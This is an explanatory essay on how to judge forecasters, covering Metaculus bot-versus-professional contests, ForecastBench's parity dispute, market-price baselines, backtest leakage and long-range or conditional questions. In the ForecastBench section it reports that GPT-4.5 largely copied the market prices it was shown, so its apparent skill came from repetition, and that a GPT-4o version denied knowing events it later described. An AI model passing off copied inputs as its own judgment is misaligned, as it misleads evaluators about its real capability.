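Choe and Ramdas (2021) object in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that when the wealth reaches 20 euros, the judge has rejected only the claim that B is at least as good as A on *every* question. A might be better on Mondays and worse for the rest of the week. They think the claim is worth testing when one forecaster has all of the other's data and more (nested information). For two unrelated forecasters, like P and Q, hardly anyone would have believed the claim before the test.

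Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average expected lead so far. Their method produces a range after every question, with a 95% probability that all the ranges contain the correct value at the time. The main version works for any score with upper and lower limits, including the Brier score, and does not require conditions to stay the same.

They tested the method on 25,165 American baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities implied by Las Vegas betting odds. Las Vegas was better, but the range did not exclude a tie until about the 10,000th game. Both forecasters were professionals with much the same information, so one would expect a small gap. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends such methods to many forecasters at once and applies them to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts.

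### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared professional human forecasters with *bots*, programs that use language models to research a question and state a probability. The results give a real example of these numbers.

Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring 2026 contest between a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots. Metaculus chose the professionals for their track records and the bots for their scores on a separate set of questions, so luck in the selection could not inflate the bots' scores in the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts.

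For each question, the bots' *head-to-head score* is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both are the probabilities given to what actually happened. This is the difference between the two log scores, multiplied by 100, with a negative number meaning that the professionals did better. On this scale A would lead B by 17 points and B would lead C by 2.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
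|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was larger than A's lead over B, and 93 questions were more than enough to show it. Metaculus calculated that the *p-value*, the probability of a lead at least that large if the teams were equally good, was 0.00001. In spring 2026, the one-sided p-value was 0.247 on 99 questions.

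For summer 2026, Wilson reports a lead of 0.26 points and a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which counts leads in either direction. Together these imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row of the table.

The bots' improvement from −20.0 in 2025 to −1.25 in 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be luck. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.784 for the further change from spring to summer, so the judge can't distinguish that change from luck.

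### What a tie shows

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would put them at least 0.26 points apart 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the teams are equally good. The same data would also be unsurprising if either the professionals or the bots were really ahead by 3 points, which is more than B's lead over C.

So the result rules out a lead like the one in 2025, but it doesn't show who is better now. Astral Codex Ten said people and AI systems were in "a statistical dead heat" after the spring Metaculus Cup, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. But Metaculus warns readers not to confuse its spring result with a tie, because there are too few questions to conclude that the true difference is zero.

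The judge can show that the difference between two teams is smaller than a margin it has chosen to ignore, but no number of questions can prove that the difference is exactly zero. If the margin were 2 points and scores varied as much as they did in spring 2026, the judge would need about 700 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference between two equally good teams is smaller than that. Detecting a true lead of 0.26 points would take about 900 contests the length of the summer one, or about three centuries at Metaculus's rate of three a year.

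The choice of measure can also make a close result look clearer than it is. In spring the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Counting wins is a bad way to compare forecasters because, like a prize for coming first, it rewards exaggerated forecasts.

Forecasters with equal scores can know different things, as DeGroot's two experts do. This may be true of the professionals and the bots, in which case a judge who can't rank them might do better to combine their forecasts than to keep asking questions until one group scores higher.

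## Telling knowledge from repetition of a public forecast

Suppose A publishes its forecasts every morning, and a fourth forecaster, D, copies them. D has no signal of its own, but its expected Brier score is 0.16, the same as A's and far better than B's. However many questions are settled, the scores will not distinguish D from A.

Holzmann and Eulert's theorem holds for D, because D knows A's forecast when it makes its own and so is better informed than B. But anyone who already reads A's forecasts learns nothing from D's, and D is useless on questions that A hasn't answered.

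Many real forecasters can do what D does, because prediction markets publish probabilities. People on these sites trade contracts that pay, say, 1 euro if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a public forecast of about 70%.

### What a forecast adds

The judge can use such a price as a *reference forecast*. A forecaster has *added information* if the best forecast anyone could make from the price and the forecaster's forecast together has a better expected score than the best one they could make from the price alone. Here are some examples from the forecasters met so far, using Brier scores:

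| Reference | Other forecaster | Reference's score | Other's score | Best combination | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D (copies A) | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| A | B | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0 |
| B | A | 0.240 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| P | Q | 0.210 | 0.215 | 0.181 | 0.029 |

B has real knowledge but adds nothing to A, who already knows everything relevant that B knows. Q adds information to P despite having a worse Brier score. So a forecaster's score, even compared with the market's, doesn't show whether the forecaster adds information.

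The judge has to get the best forecast it can from the price alone before crediting a forecaster with improving on it. Suppose the price matches the forecasts of the overconfident expert, who said 99% or 1% and scored 0.196. Mixing 61% of this price with 39% of C's constant 50% gives forecasts of about 80% or 20%, which score 0.16. The improvement comes only from correcting the price's overconfidence, which the judge could have done without C by recalibrating the price.

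Subtracting the market price's score from each forecaster's score can't change the ranking if everyone answers the same questions, because every score shifts by the same amount. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, makes this point. In one round of forecasts from July 2024, the market price had a better Brier score than all 130 AI entries, and the entry that ranked first after the subtraction was one that had been shown the price.

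The preprint instead fits a statistical model to the outcomes:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast,

where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). It fits the model once without the last term and once with it. Added information is the improvement in the average log score. Since a and b already recalibrate the price, C would get no credit in the example above. Even a useless forecast improves the fit by about 1/(2n) over n questions, because an extra coefficient always allows a closer match to chance patterns, so the preprint subtracts this amount. On this scale B adds 0.020 to C, and Q adds 0.086 to P.

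### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how hard it can be to separate knowledge from repetition. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) built it entirely from questions about the future, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. A new set comes out every two weeks and now has 250 questions of each of two kinds.

A program writes the *dataset questions* from templates, using public data such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots than its recent average. The *market questions* come from four forecasting platforms, and one asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. (Not all four platforms use money, but "price" will do for the public forecast on any of them.)

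Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, have answered ForecastBench questions only once, in July 2024. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions. The benchmark therefore adjusts scores for question difficulty.

On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due from the forecaster's squared error. If a forecaster says 70%, the price is 60% and the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative score means the forecaster beat the price. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together. This is like rating two chess players who have never met by their results against shared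 opponents. The comparison between the humans of 2024 and an AI system of 2026 relies on a chain of other AI models.

On the main leaderboard, entrants also receive the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. At the time, it was the best model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

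### The dispute over parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Its one-sided tests for a difference in overall accuracy between each leading system and the superforecasters gave p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system from a named team to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

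None of these p-values is small enough to show a difference, but as with the Metaculus results, that doesn't prove equality. The Institute cautioned that the human forecasts date from 2024, that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

In the same month, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that continuously improving machines had been compared with a snapshot of human forecasting. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. The reply also complained that the Institute's announcement didn't mention GPT-4.5's copying, and that nobody had checked whether the new leading models were copying too.

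Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that it sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its factual points are still correct, and the Institute had published most of them first. But the 0.994 correlation is for a model from early 2025 and doesn't show how Cassi's system works.

In a Financial Times test, an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. In explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which its score alone would not have revealed.

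In *The Copier Line*, an August forum post, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 settled market questions, beat the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, meant to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged entries, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

Two came close. Cassi's system beat the price by 0.022 in Brier score (uncorrected p = 0.004), and the superforecasters' median beat it by 0.017 (uncorrected p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out after it had come top on largely the same questions.

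The test is also a little harsh, because it uses the price on the due date, ten days later than the one entrants saw. But on the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than submitting the older price unchanged would have.

These results are compatible with the Institute's, since Cassi's system and the superforecasters may be equally accurate and both slightly better than the market. ForecastBench can't show much more until humans and machines answer the same questions, as they do in the Metaculus contests that Wilson analysed. The Institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results from it by early December.

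Good Judgment has since offered evidence that its forecasters can beat a market. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that they scored 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket's prices (lower is better), assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. In Iowa the two forecasts were 9 percentage points apart. If that was typical, the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores could be as large as 0.0225 even if the races were independent, which races decided on the same night are not. Luck could therefore easily explain a lead of 0.015.

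### Trailing the market and still improving on it

Dominus's 442 entries may still contain information that the market lacks, just as Q's forecasts contain information that P's lack. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested whether their own system's forecasts contain such information. In the system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents search the news independently. A supervising agent then looks into their disagreements, and a final correction moves the probabilities away from 50%.

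They ran it on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology, taken from busy prediction markets. They then looked for the weighted average of the system's forecast and the market price that gave the best Brier score, and tested it on questions left out of the fitting:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| Market price | 0.111 |
| Weighted average | 0.106 |

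The average gave the AI a weight of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.47. If the AI had been repeating the market price with some noise, as B repeats A, its weight should have been close to zero. Someone who ranked the two would have put the market first, and ignoring the AI for that reason would have made their forecasts less accurate.

There are two reasons for caution. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each used on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. The comparison also uses the raw market price, so if the market was somewhat overconfident, part of the gain could have come from pulling its forecasts towards the middle, which C could have done too.

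On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, the result was reversed. The AI scored 0.075 and the price 0.097, and combining them gave 0.079, no better than the AI alone. But the AI already had the price in its prompt when it scored 0.075, so combining the two may have added no new information. Without the price, the AI scored 0.085. Alur and colleagues also noticed that the best overall AI entry in the original benchmark scored 0.109 on these questions with access to the price, and would have scored better by submitting the price itself.

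*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026. Adding the standard set of models' forecasts to the market price improved the log score by an average of 0.001, a small fraction of what B adds to C. Newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters, in their single round, added about 0.09, roughly as much as Q adds to P. On the 56 questions that both groups answered, the superforecasters added 0.087 more than the models, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.177.

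This shows less about AI in general than the preprint's title suggests. The benchmark's organisers run most of these models with a simple prompt and no access to news, so the models will seldom know something traders don't. The AIA Forecaster does search the news, which may explain why it added something. In the preprint, systems from outside teams, many of which do research, added 0.004 on average, but almost nothing when their best round was excluded.

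The superforecasters' figure may also be too high. The preprint seems to compare their forecasts with the older market price, so those who kept reading the news until the deadline could appear to add information that the market price already reflected by then.

### Backtests that leak the answer

Alur and colleagues obtained their 1,610 outcomes quickly with a *backtest*. They asked the system about events that had already happened and tried to restrict it to information from before each forecast date. A backtest can supply thousands of settled questions in a day, but if the restriction fails, the forecaster may be repeating the outcome itself.

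Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe three ways in which this happens.

The model may have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but the model may still have learned about later events. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it might have guessed, since newspapers in October had already discussed a possible visit. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that asking a model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge is too recent.

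Search engines also leak later information when a search is limited to old pages. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and a modern search engine uses later data to rank old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the Covid-19 pandemic.

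The third leak does not depend on data. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. A model that knows the year can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been settled before she would have turned 100 in 2026. The answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and 10% in another, could be deduced this way. Researchers can prevent this by using only questions for which every possible answer would be known by now.

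Leaked answers distort measures of added information even more than they distort ordinary scores, because the market price was set before the outcome was known. A system that had leaked answers to 5% of the 1,610 questions and copied the market price on the rest would score about 0.105, slightly better than the weighted average that Alur and colleagues found.

They had a language model flag search results containing later information, and estimated that about 1.65% of all results did. Removing every flagged response on ForecastBench raised the system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they checked 502 search records by hand, they found 25 leaks, 9 of which the model had missed. A forecast may also draw on many searches, so the share of questions affected could be well above 1.65%.

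Their best protection against mistaking a repeated public forecast for knowledge was a live test on 64 markets whose outcomes nobody knew yet. The system, which could not see prices, scored 0.100 and the market scored 0.111. This is encouraging, but they say 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart.

### What the judge has to control

A judge who wants to measure the information forecasters add has to control what they can see, preferably by running the same forecaster with and without the market price. Checking whether forecasts resemble the price is not enough, because a forecaster could have arrived at a similar estimate independently.

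ForecastBench tests its own models with and without the market price and reports the results on the *Brier Index*, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Dominus found that the models' median index on market questions was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9. Almost all of the models' apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the price. The judge can't run this experiment on outside entrants, because they may look up prices even if the judge doesn't supply them.

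The judge should also record the price at the moment each forecaster submits a forecast, because prices can become more accurate over time. Over 3,175 settled questions, the price that ForecastBench showed to entrants had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price ten days later had one of 0.0767 (lower is better). Someone who copied the later price would seem to add information to the earlier one.

Adjusting for difficulty can't fully replace giving everyone the same questions. Subtracting the market's error works only if a forecaster's lead over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average entry did better relative to the market when the price was near 50% than when it was near 0% or 100%, and the difference of 0.035 was twice the superforecasters' lead. An entrant who happened to get more uncertain questions could therefore gain an advantage. The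 superforecasters apparently didn't gain from this, since correcting for their mix of questions changed their lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

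## When outcomes come late or never come

Even a judge that carefully controls what forecasters can see needs outcomes to score them, and for many important questions the outcomes won't arrive in time. Some may come long after the decision. A government setting its nuclear policy today can't wait 25 years to learn whose forecasts were best. Other questions may depend on a condition that is never met. If a central bank leaves interest rates alone, nobody will find out what a rise would have done. Or the event may leave no one to score the forecasts, as human extinction would.

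### The transfer premise

When an outcome is merely late, the judge can rank the forecasters on questions that have already settled. This relies on the *transfer premise*, the assumption that whoever ranks higher on settled questions also ranks higher on open ones.

Holzmann and Eulert's theorem would justify the premise if the same forecaster were better informed about both sets of questions and made ideal use of its information on both. But results on settled questions are evidence only about the knowledge that bears on those questions. Suppose forecaster A uses satellite pictures of clouds, which justify saying 80% or 20% about rain tomorrow but only 50% about rain on a given day next summer. Forecaster E uses ocean temperatures, which don't help with tomorrow but justify saying 60% or 40% about next summer. On tomorrow's rain, A's average Brier score is 0.16 and E's is 0.25, where lower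 is better. On next summer's rain, E's is 0.24 and A's is 0.25. A judge who ranked them by their results on a million short-range questions would still pick the wrong forecaster for the long-range ones.

A weaker version of the premise is that the two kinds of skill tend to go together. Suppose that both are normally distributed across forecasters, with a correlation of r, and that the judge compares two forecasters picked at random. The one with more short-range skill then also has more long-range skill with probability

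1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

This is 50% if r is 0, 67% if r is 0.5, and 86% if r is 0.9. So even with a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, the judge ranks one pair in three wrongly, assuming it has measured short-range skill perfectly.

The way judges choose questions can also make the premise false. A contest that must finish this year uses questions that settle this year, and on most of these the safe forecast is that little will change. A forecaster who always expects little to change may do well in such contests but badly when forecasting decades ahead.

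Direct evidence is scarce because it has to come from forecasts recorded long ago. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to settle

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored some forecasts that were precise enough. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, and also asked about 40 possible border changes and secessions. Some of the forecasters specialised in the subject and the rest were well-educated generalists. The last answers came in 2022. These are the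 average Brier scores, with a simple rule for comparison:

| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons | Always says 0% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders | Always says 0% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

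On nuclear weapons, the specialists led at both 5 and 25 years. Nearly all of their advantage was in refinement (0.032 against 0.054 over all three periods), so they were better at telling which countries would go nuclear. On borders, specialists had no lead at either 5 or 25 years. A judge who ranked the two groups on the 5-year questions would therefore have got the 25-year ranking right for both subjects.

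That judge would have been wrong about the rule that always assigns a probability of 0%. On nuclear weapons, the rule beat the generalists at 5 years, when almost nothing had happened, but clearly lost to them at 10 and 25 years.

This is encouraging for the transfer premise within a single subject, but it rests on very few events. Of the countries in the study, only India, Pakistan and North Korea declared themselves nuclear powers. The specialists' 25-year forecasts for these countries averaged between 71% and 75%, and the generalists' between 51% and 54%. The forecast periods also overlap. Pakistan's 1998 tests count as a success at 5, 10 and 25 years for everyone who predicted them in 1997, so part of the specialists' lead at 25 years is their lead at 5 years counted again. Tetlock and colleagues list small samples and rushed forecasters among the study's faults.

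*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, favours the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation of why specialist knowledge helped in forecasting nuclear proliferation but not border changes. He suggested that a country needs a fairly short list of things to build a bomb, which a specialist can learn, while borders change for many different reasons, most of them local. Treisman proposed this after seeing the results, but if he is right, a judge should expect skill to last longer where the causes are regular.

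The 1997 group also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Forecaster | By 2007 | By 2022 | By 2047 | By 2097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

Nobody had done so by 2022, which gives the specialists the better scores so far. But the two groups nearly agree about 2047 and 2097, so the judge will reach about the same estimate for those dates whichever group it trusts.

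The specialists' lead also depends on there having been no nuclear war. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have done worse than the others on this question, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73. Nobody can rerun history to find out how lucky the world was, but if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a war.

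### Accurate forecasters with different fears

A larger study aimed to learn whether accuracy on short-range questions could show whose long-range forecasts to believe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others in 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

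Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public, but no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The correlations between a person's accuracy and their views on long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

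The transfer premise would be of little use here even if it were true. The accurate and inaccurate forecasters held much the same range of long-run views, so giving more weight to the accurate ones would hardly change the overall estimate. The similarity doesn't refute the premise, because nobody yet knows which of those views are right.

The result could still change. Chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction among 169 people, and 38 questions measure skill so roughly that a real link would look weaker than it is. The next group of questions settles in 2030.

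### Proven forecasters on AI progress

Superforecasters earned their title mostly in geopolitics. AI progress is a good test of whether their skill transfers to another subject, and so far they have done badly. The tournament included four questions about AI for which the Institute reports the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
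| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four questions were independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on how fast AI improved, and if they count as only one question, the ratio is about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is somewhere in between.

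Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts were more accurate on AI, so a judge who had ranked the groups by their hydrogen forecasts would have picked the wrong group for AI.

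The best-known miss came this year. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved by then. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its AI agents had solved the problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with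 several proof-checking programs.

How much should this lower the judge's opinion of the people who said 5%? Compare them with someone who said 30%. The likelihood ratio is

0.30 / 0.05 = 6,

so the outcome favours the person who said 30% by 6 to 1. A judge who had no previous opinion of the two would now be 86% confident that the 30% forecaster was the better informed, if one of them had the right probability. But suppose an excellent record in geopolitics had persuaded the judge to favour the 5% forecaster by 20 to 1. It would still favour that forecaster by 20 to 6, or 77%.

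The Riemann proof doesn't double this evidence, because the Navier–Stokes result had already settled the question. It does count against forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that just before the announcement Metaculus users expected a solution around 2035, though many don't keep their forecasts up to date. Claude had put the chance of a solution within a 40-day window at 0.05%, a hundredth of the probability given by anyone who said 5%. But people pass such forecasts around because they turned out to be wrong, so a judge shouldn't treat them as a fair sample.

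A review of many forecasts is more informative than any single miss. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

The boldest forecaster is not necessarily the best. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that Kokotajlo helped to write. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%. In a period of fast progress, people who always expect fast progress will outperform other forecasters whether or not they know anything, so company leaders'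 good results could reflect inside knowledge or habitual optimism.

Forecasting skill still seems not to transfer from geopolitics to AI. This failure appears in the tournament, Todd's review and the Millennium question, although it has the same cause in all three.

A judge who wants to know about AI should therefore prefer records of forecasting AI to records of forecasting elections and wars. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), written before most of these results came in, gave a 40% chance that it would be better to look for machine-learning professionals keen on forecasting than to rely on generalists.

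### Scoring "when" questions too early

Many forecasts about AI concern dates, and a judge who scores these early can get the ranking wrong even without assuming any transfer. Tetlock and Karger (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The question resolved yes 14 years early, but it could not have resolved no before 2040.

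Suppose 60 of 100 questions of this kind will eventually turn out yes. One forecaster says 60% on every question and another says 95%. Only yeses settle before the deadline, so a judge who scores just the settled questions at that point ranks the 95% forecaster first, with an average Brier score of 0.0025 against 0.16 (lower is better). Once the deadline passes, the judge can score all 100 questions, and the 60% forecaster ranks first, with 0.24 against 0.36.

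Averaging a forecaster's daily scores can create a similar bias. Suppose a question stays open for two days unless the event happens, and the event can happen only on the first day, with a probability of 20%. If it happens, the first day's forecast makes up the whole score. If not, that forecast makes up only half. The best first-day report is then

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 33%,

not the honest 20%. technicalities and Misha_Yagudin point out that the Good Judgment Project's scoring had this flaw.

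The simulation in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* shows that scoring forecasts early can be very misleading. LowInfoLucy, ModInfoMuli, HighInfoHannah and the two biased forecasters predict when each of 10,000 products will fail. The average product lasts six months. After four months only about 21% have failed, and the other lifetimes are *censored*, meaning the judge knows only that they exceed four months. The table gives average scores (lower is better) for three ways of handling the censored lifetimes. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

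| What the judge scores | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only products that failed within 4 months | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| All products, up to 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
| All products, up to 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |

In the top row, PessimisticPenny beats Hannah because Penny always expects products to fail too soon, and the judge has looked only at products that did fail soon.

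The remedy is to score every product, but only on what the forecasters said about the period before the cut-off. A forecast of when something will happen contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline: the chance that it will happen within one month, within two, and so on. At six months, the judge knows the answers for all deadlines up to six months, including for products that are still working. It can therefore add up the Brier scores for those deadlines:

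score = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − y(s))² ds.

Here τ is the cut-off, F(s) is the forecast probability that the product fails by time s, and y(s) is 1 if it has failed by then and 0 if not. With this score, Hannah correctly ranks first at both cut-offs.

The forecasters must state enough for the judge to do this. A full set of probabilities is enough, and so is a median date, if the judge uses a suitable score. An average date isn't enough, because it depends on how late the last failures will be, and no score for it can be sound while those lifetimes are censored.

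Even a sound early score covers only the period before the cut-off. OptimisticOmar beats Muli at six months but loses to him at twelve. Omar knows more, but he expects products to last too long, and this error hurts his score more at later deadlines. A judge who stopped at six months would need the transfer premise to rank them for the rest of the year.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Some questions never resolve. Suppose a city asks forecasters for the chance of a serious accident on a road next year, with a lower speed limit and without one. The city will either lower the limit or keep it, so the judge can score only one of the two forecasts. If the city always chooses the option the forecasters prefer, the judge may never discover a mistake about the rejected option.

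The city can fix this by sometimes choosing at random. Say it has hundreds of similar roads and lowers the limit on each with a probability of 10%. When it does, the judge scores the forecast for the lower limit and multiplies the score by 10. When it doesn't, that forecast counts as zero. If S is the score the forecast would have received, its expected value is

0.1 × 10S + 0.9 × 0 = S,

the same as if the judge could see what happened under the lower limit on every road. The price is noise, since a few roads now count ten times over, so the judge needs more of them.

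Random choice also solves the subtler problem that an event can predict an outcome without causing it. Alexander asks, for example, whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win the next election. A voter wants to know what a Democratic victory would *cause*. But a weak economy may help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, without their having caused it.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. The Democrats win 80% of the time when it is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows 60% of the time after a weak economy and 20% of the time after a strong one, whoever wins. Then

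- chance of recession if the Democrats win: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%;
- chance of recession if they lose: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%.

A forecaster who says 52% if one candidate wins and 28% if the other does has given the correct conditional chances, with an expected Brier score of 0.226. A forecaster who says 40% either way has correctly seen that the winner makes no difference, but has a worse expected score of 0.24. The judge will therefore rank the first forecaster higher, even though a voter who reads the first forecaster's numbers as the effect of electing each candidate will be badly misled. If a coin toss decided the election, the economy couldn't influence who won, and both chances would be 40%. Cities can set speed limits by coin toss, but no country will decide an election that way.

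Alexander describes another approach: asking for separate forecasts for each state of the economy and for every other factor that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which are too many for people to forecast but easy for an AI system. At least one company does something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The forecasts will be hard to check against real events because only one combination will occur.

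### Replaying history in a game

The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, as a setting in which every branch can be scored. Researchers can save a game, ask forecasters what will happen, and play on from the same point as often as they like. They can also change one thing in the saved game, such as whether a player declares war, and measure its effect directly.

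Replays give the judge a good estimate of the true probability, which it never has in real life. If an event has an 80% chance, its frequency over 100 replays will usually be within 8 percentage points of that. The judge can then tell from a single question that a forecaster who said 80% was more accurate than one who said 60%.

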